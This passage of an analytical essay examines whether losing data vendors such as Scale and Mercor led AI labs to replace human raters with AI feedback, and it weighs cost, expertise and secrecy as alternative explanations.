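| xAI | Reportedly looked to leave Scale, June 2025 | Cut generalists, hired specialists, then paused hiring |
| Meta | Suspended Mercor, April 2026 | Unknown |
| Anthropic | Kept Mercor after the breach | Had published its AI feedback method in 2022; buys from many environment companies |

Anthropic fits the theory least well. It moved to AI feedback well before either shock and kept using Mercor after the breach. Google's researchers compared AI and human labels in 2023, and OpenAI published ways of training on written rules in 2024. All three companies had the methods before June 2025, so the shocks can't explain where the methods came from, though a shock could still have made the companies use them more.

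The rater cuts at Google and xAI are easier to explain if the companies wanted less of that kind of work than if they were reacting to the loss of a vendor. Google planned to leave Scale in the same year that GlobalLogic cut its raters, and xAI dismissed 500 of its own tutors three months after reportedly looking to leave Scale. But a company left short of raters by the loss of its largest supplier would normally keep the ones it has. xAI also recruits most of its trainers directly, so a vendor's troubles should affect it less than they affect its rivals.

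The loss of Scale was also less complete than it looked. In September 2025 Scale's interim chief, Jason Droege, said the company was still working with Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and Scale told The Verge that its data business had grown every month since the deal. Kourabi and Patel wrote four months later that several labs had mostly stopped using Scale. Both accounts can be true if the labs kept some small contracts. Scale has an incentive to overstate its recovery, but any of the customers Droege named could easily have contradicted him.

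That makes the episode weaker evidence either way. A lab that kept some of its work at Scale and moved the rest to Mercor had little need for a judge model, so we can't tell from its behaviour what would happen if human labour became unavailable. The labs had prepared for this kind of trouble by spreading their orders across vendors. The Verge reports that all the large developers use several data suppliers, and Kourabi and Patel believe that Anthropic works with more than a dozen environment companies, partly to drive prices down.

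A change in training methods can also cause a vendor to lose customers, which is how OpenAI explained its exit from Scale. The Verge gives an older example in Appen, an Australian vendor that depended on Microsoft, Apple, Meta, Google and Amazon for 80% of its revenue. Its market value fell by 97% between August 2020 and late 2025. The labs' changing needs may have led them both to use fewer of Appen's raters and to use more AI feedback, so seeing the two together isn't enough to conclude that losing the vendor caused the switch.

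### Supply shocks, cost and secrecy

Losing a vendor clearly affects where labs buy human data, as Google's search for other vendors showed, but there is only weak evidence that it makes labs replace people with models. No lab has given vendor loss as a reason for doing so, and none of the affected labs has visibly moved further toward AI-generated feedback than Anthropic.

Losing a vendor could still have an indirect effect. In late 2025 Garrett Lord, the head of Handshake, said the company had more demand than it could meet. If specialists became scarce or expensive after labs left Scale, a lab waiting for them might have given more of the work to a judge model. Meta might have done this after leaving Mercor, but it hasn't published a record of what people and models each labelled before and after April 2026, which would be needed to find out.

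The evidence on cost is much stronger, at least for routine comparisons, because AI labels were already far cheaper than human ones in 2023. Every lab has this incentive, including those that never lost a vendor, and it predates the shocks. But the prices don't show why any particular lab acted. A lab may care more about speed, because a vendor's weekly deliveries are too slow for a training run in which each of thousands of answers must be judged.

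Cost also doesn't explain why labs keep buying expert data at $10 or more a label. One reason may be that the data is a small part of their spending. Barber and Denain put OpenAI's projected spending on computing for research and development at around $19 billion in 2026. If it spent $1 billion a year on human data, that would add only about 5%. Saving half of that $1 billion by using worse data would lose money overall if even a few per cent of the computing were wasted as a result.

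Better AI judges and a need for expertise together explain more of the pattern than price alone. As models became good enough to make simple comparisons, generalist raters lost some of their value, and labs needed specialists to find the remaining faults and set standards for harder work. That would account for xAI's plan to replace generalists with specialists, OpenAI's complaint about Scale, and the growth of Mercor and Handshake. It doesn't explain why xAI later paused hiring specialists, unless models were beginning to do some of their work too.

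There is moderate evidence that secrecy is one reason labs bring human raters in-house, but little evidence that it leads labs to replace them with models. Kourabi and Patel say OpenAI is building its own human data team to depend less on Surge, Mercor and Handshake, and they expect this to save money too. Such a team changes who employs the raters, but people still do the work.

Chinese labs may soon provide a better test. In *America Must Protect Its Training Data*, Dagher (2026) argues that the US government could use existing law to stop American vendors from selling to Chinese labs. That would cut off several large buyers at once, for reasons unrelated to the price or quality of the data. The labs could turn to Chinese vendors, which local investors are already trying to build up, according to Kourabi and Patel. Or they could use more AI feedback, perhaps from American models, as DeepSeek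 is accused of doing with Claude. If Chinese vendors' orders rose by much less than the roughly $500 million the labs now reportedly spend in the United States, that would be the first good evidence that losing vendors had pushed labs away from human raters.
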